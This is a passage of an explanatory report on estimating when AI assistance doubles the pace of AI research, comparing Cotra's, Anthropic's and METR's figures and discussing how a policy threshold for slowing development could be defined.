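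People also disagreed about how much help from AI would be needed to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its methods. If compute grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need to get four to nine times as much done. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. In April, Anthropic observed fourfold help and estimated that doubling the pace would take ten times as much, which implies about fortyfold.

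By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported that they were about 12 times as productive. That would be enough by Cotra's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's. According to Infobae, METR regarded the staff's figures as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly in informal polls and one person's speed is not the same as the whole company's. METR's figure of 1.9 came from the index, not from the staff's figures, but the disagreement shows that two careful estimates of the same quantity can differ by a factor of four.

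Yudkowsky's argument fits this episode fairly well. Anthropic had written the threshold and given outsiders unusual access, yet informed people still disagreed about whether it had been crossed. But Grace was right that action need not wait for agreement. In September, two months before METR reported, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. A threshold would give better warning if the policy named in advance the index, the comparison period and an outside body to decide whether it had been crossed.
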